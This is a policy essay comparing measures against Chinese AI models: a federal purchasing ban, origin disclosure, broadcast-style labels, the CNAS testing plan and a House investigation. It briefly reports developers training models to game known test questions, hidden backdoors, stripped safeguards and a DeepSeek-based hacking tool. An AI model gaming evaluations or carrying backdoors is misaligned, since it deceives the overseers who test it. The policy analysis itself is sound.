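The order names only DeepSeek, so it would not have affected the government website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Moolenaar's bill would cover that model too. He calls the bill the No Adversarial AI Act in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

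Other governments acted earlier, with Taiwan and Australia barring DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025 and the Czech Republic doing the same that July. China has gone further against American AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

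A purchasing ban is easy to defend legally, because a government can generally choose its own suppliers, and the WTO's services treaty exempts what it buys for its own use. The ban does very little to limit influence on public opinion, since a student in Ohio can still ask the DeepSeek app about Xinjiang, but it may affect the public indirectly. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect software firms and cloud providers to consider the ban when they choose models. A company that sells one product to both agencies and the public may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek for everyone, which would give the government part of the effect of a wider ban without having to justify one.

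### Disclosing a model's origin

Reuters reported in November 2026 that discussions between the Treasury and the White House science office had produced a plan to require companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to The Jerusalem Post, which carried the report, officials wanted to discourage use of the models through a "name and shame" campaign, without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

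A notice on a website is a poor way to inform users, because a traveller asking Airbnb's agent for a refund is unlikely to look for it. But it can shame a company even if only journalists and congressional staff read it. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a way to change which models companies choose, and its main cost would be the higher price of the models they switched to. Airbnb would face the same pressure as a company with a news assistant, although its agent rarely has reason to discuss politics.

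Disclosure rules that shame companies could also face legal challenges. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule on minerals that finance war in the Congo. That part required some manufacturers to say on their websites that their products had not been found "conflict free", and the court held that this compelled speech violated the First Amendment. A plain statement that a service uses Qwen, a model developed by Alibaba in China, would be legally safer than one that described the model as a threat.

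### What happened to the broadcasting labels

American broadcasters already have to disclose some foreign influence. Since 2022, a station that leases airtime to a foreign government, or to someone acting for one, has had to name the government body and country when the programme airs. Listeners hear this disclosure during the programme, unlike a notice on a company's website. Radio Ink's *FCC Sets New Deadline for Foreign Sponsorship Compliance* traces the rule to an FCC inquiry into material such as Radio Sputnik, a Russian state service that American stations carried.

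The FCC had more trouble deciding how thoroughly a station must check for a foreign sponsor. It first required stations to check federal sources themselves. The National Association of Broadcasters sued, and in 2022 an appeals court struck down that duty but left the labeling requirement in place. The court found that sponsorship law only requires stations to ask their employees and the people they deal with directly.

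In 2024 the FCC voted 3–2 to adopt a replacement. TV Technology's *FCC Delays Implementation of Foreign Sponsorship Rules* explains that a station must now get either a signed certification from whoever leases the airtime or screenshots showing that the lessee isn't in the government's databases of foreign agents and foreign media outlets. The new rule also covered political issue advertising and paid public service announcements. The NAB objected that stations would have to collect certificates from obviously domestic customers, such as schools and local governments, and that the rule could discourage protected speech.

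After two delays, the checks became compulsory on 7 June 2026 for new leases, and for older ones when they are renewed. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Further Delays* (2026) reports that the FCC suspended the checks on issue advertising and announcements for up to two more years. The agency wanted to weigh the burden against the benefit, and it noted that nothing in its record showed foreign governments paying for such material. Stations must still disclose any foreign government sponsor they know of. No compliance figures since June seem to be public.

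A disclosure law for AI would raise the same question of how far a company must look. Airbnb knows that it uses Qwen, but an insurer that buys a claims assistant may not know which model the assistant uses. The law could copy the certificates and have each supplier tell the next what its model was built on. This would be cheap for honest companies, but it wouldn't expose a supplier that lied or had itself been misled.

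### Whether labels change what people believe

The little direct evidence on AI comes from experiments by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst and by DiGiuseppe and Robison. Telling people that a chatbot was Chinese did not detectably change how well it persuaded them, but warning them of political bias did.

In a 2020 study, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people election misinformation from RT on YouTube. A label disclosing the channel's link to the Russian state could reduce the misinformation's effect, but only when the label was prominent enough for viewers to notice.

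A "Made in China" label is also a poor guide to which answers to doubt. A Kenyan student who asks Kimi about recipes sees the same warning as when she asks about opposition parties, where Kimi is much more likely to be wrong. Readers who see the same warning everywhere may stop noticing it or distrust good answers along with bad ones. A short note beside answers on subjects where tests have found a problem would help her more, but someone would have to run those tests first.

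Labels could also go on an assistant's sources. If ChatGPT cites RT, or a site that has reposted an RT article, a label could say that the material comes from Russian state media. This would address indirect influence that neither an ownership limit nor a label on the model would address. It would work only for pages the assistant retrieves, because an official phrase that the model learned in training has no link to label.

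### The plan to test, standardise and restrict

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that labelling services that use Chinese models would be "meaningless" without public evaluations. The article, by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes three steps.

The first alternative is for the government to test Chinese models soon after release and publish the results. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has been slow to do this. It tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took days. According to the plan, $60 million a year could pay for a well-equipped CAISI that regularly tests Chinese models as part of its work.

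The second step is to turn the tests into standards, which would cover, among other things, how easily an attacker can hijack a model, whether it contains hidden backdoors, and its "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Cloud companies and large customers would first adopt the standards voluntarily, and government contracts would later require them, as happened with an earlier federal standard for protecting sensitive information. Customers now get little help from the companies that host Chinese models. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1, but it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly.

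In the third step, the Commerce Department would use the results to restrict models. It could bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or from sending requests to their developers' servers. This step is no longer milder than an ownership limit, because it might stop Amazon from running DeepSeek's weights, which an ownership limit allows.

Under one of the plan's precedents, officials could ban a product without the tests. In 2024 the department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, however well the software worked. If officials treated Moonshot the same way, they could ban Kimi even if it passed every test. The plan's other precedent, a 2025 rule on connected vehicles, also depends on whether a supplier is subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, but the tests could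 help decide which models and uses a similar rule for AI should cover.

The first two steps are useful on their own. Testers examine the answers, so they can find a slant whether it came from a law, a developer's training data or an owner's instructions. Published results would help a company choose a model and help a regulator see whether retraining had worked. They would also help anyone defending a restriction in court, as the plan points out.

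However, tests can miss problems that testers don't think to look for. Few testers would have thought to ask DeepSeek about the Great Wall, and a model can write worse code when a prompt merely mentions Tibet. A developer could also train a model to do well on known questions. Testers can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but outsiders then find it harder to judge whether those questions were fair.

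Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, regardless of where it was developed, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A government could make access to its market depend on passing. These tests would avoid arguments about political bias, but they would also leave slanted answers unaddressed. They would therefore remove the security reason for an ownership rule but not the reason based on influence.

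### Choosing a neutral standard

The CNAS plan treats ideological alignment as measurable. Researchers have measured it, but each had to decide what counted as a good answer. The plan's examples of party talking points that Chinese models repeat include denying the Tiananmen Square massacre and presenting Beijing's territorial claims as settled. A tester can check the denial against the historical record because it is a false statement about an event. The territorial claims are disputed, so the tester has to decide, as Ko did, how an unslanted model would describe Taiwan's status.

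A tester can avoid some of these decisions by comparing a model's answers to nearly identical requests. Liu and colleagues changed only the place names in requests for help with political activity, and the Oversight Board asked for the same flyers about different leaders, so neither had to write an official account of Chinese politics. This method works well for measuring whether a model will help, but less well for measuring the opinions it expresses, because a model would pass if it praised every government equally or refused to criticise anybody.

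The choice is more dangerous when a government makes it. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" directed federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology to avoid. People who agree with the president may consider that neutral, but others will see an official standard that takes one side. Earlier that year, the White House barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed it. An official writing test questions under the same pressure could mark "Gulf of Mexico" as a wrong answer.

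China's regulator requires developers to test their models' political answers before launch, which is one reason for the refusals that worry foreign critics. Carvao writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the American push to test powerful models closely resembles the Chinese system. The resemblance is mostly procedural, because a test for hacking ability does not assess a model's political answers. It would be much closer if models had to pass an ideological test before public release. Such a requirement would also raise First Amendment problems in the United States, because it would depend directly on what the model says.

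The safest form of testing has no pass mark. A public body could pay several independent groups to test the leading models, including American ones, and publish the questions and answers after each round so that readers could assess the testers' work. The CNAS plan proposes standing joint assessments with allied governments, which would make it harder for one administration to distort the results. But allies share many assumptions, and a Brazilian or Indian university might ask questions about American foreign policy that the allies had not considered.

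### Publishing what governments ask for

Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that AI companies should disclose how they train and test their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced the models' answers. He also wants independent experts to assess the companies continuously.

A company could publish the requests it gets from governments, as Google has done for removal requests since 2010. It could also tell a user in Brisbane that it had blocked a flyer about Thailand's king because of Thai law. This notice would have to come from the company's records, because a model's explanations for its refusals are unreliable.

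Such reports would be most useful for American assistants, because people abroad have so little evidence of what the US government asks for. They would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to define neutrality. But they depend on the developer being free to publish, and Moonshot is unlikely to list its instructions from the Chinese internet regulator. They would also miss influence that involves no request, such as scripted news in the training data or interference by an owner who dislikes an answer. After the "white genocide" incident, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions, which lets outsiders see one way an owner might interfere, but not what the company did in training.

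### Security and dependence in the House report

In November 2026 two House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Only part of it concerns what the models say. The House Committee on Homeland Security lists five findings:

- Companies across the economy use Chinese open-weight models, and much of this use is hard to track.
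- The models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
- Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to capabilities they extracted from American models.
- China promotes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
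- The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

The chairmen say that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into a company's work, but most of their examples concern security. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They also warn that anyone with a few thousand dollars can strip the safeguards from a powerful new model by the Chinese company Zhipu, and they describe an attack on South Korean banks that used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

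An ownership limit wouldn't have helped against that attack, because the attacker needed a copy of the weights, not a Chinese-owned app. A label or a test of political answers wouldn't have helped either, though better defences might have.

The comparison with Huawei is more useful for thinking about dependence, though it has limits. A carrier had to send workers to replace equipment on its towers, whereas a company that rents a model through an API can sometimes switch within days. The chairmen reply that copies are harder to trace than equipment, and that replacing a model built into other products can take months. A licence can also create dependence. Kimi K3's requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. An American host could therefore need a Chinese company's permission even with the weights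 on its own machines.

The committees group their recommendations under five headings: an American alternative, knowledge of "what is running", shared threat information and stronger defences, penalties for illicit extraction, and durable rules agreed with allies. None of these is a cap on foreign shareholding. Companies chose the Chinese models largely to save money, and supporting a good American open-weight model would probably do the most to address that. Other countries would still depend on a foreign developer, but it would be an American company instead of Moonshot.

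### How the measures compare

Premise 5 looks weak when the concern is slanted answers. Published tests cover kinds of influence that an ownership limit misses, and they don't take an assistant away from anyone. But they reveal a slant without removing it, so they depend on developers, customers and users to act on the results. The premise is stronger for an app that sends conversations to an adversary's territory, because labels and tests don't stop that transfer. Even then, a government could try enforcing data rules first.

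| Measure | Direct state influence | Indirect state influence | Owner influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government purchases | Reduces it inside government | No effect | No effect |
| Notice of a model's origin | Warns users, but leaves the answers unchanged | No effect | Little effect, unless it also names the owner |
| Labels on state media that an assistant cites | Little effect | Helps with search results, but not training text | No effect |
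| Published tests of answers | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if testers ask about the owner's interests |
| Published government requests | Reveals it where the developer is free to publish | No effect | No effect |
| Published standing instructions | Can reveal part of it | No effect | Can reveal part of it |
| CNAS restrictions on Chinese models | Could remove affected models, even from American hosts | No effect on other countries' models | No effect on domestic owners |
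| Support for a domestic open-weight model | Gives companies an alternative | No effect | May replace a foreign owner's influence with a domestic one's |
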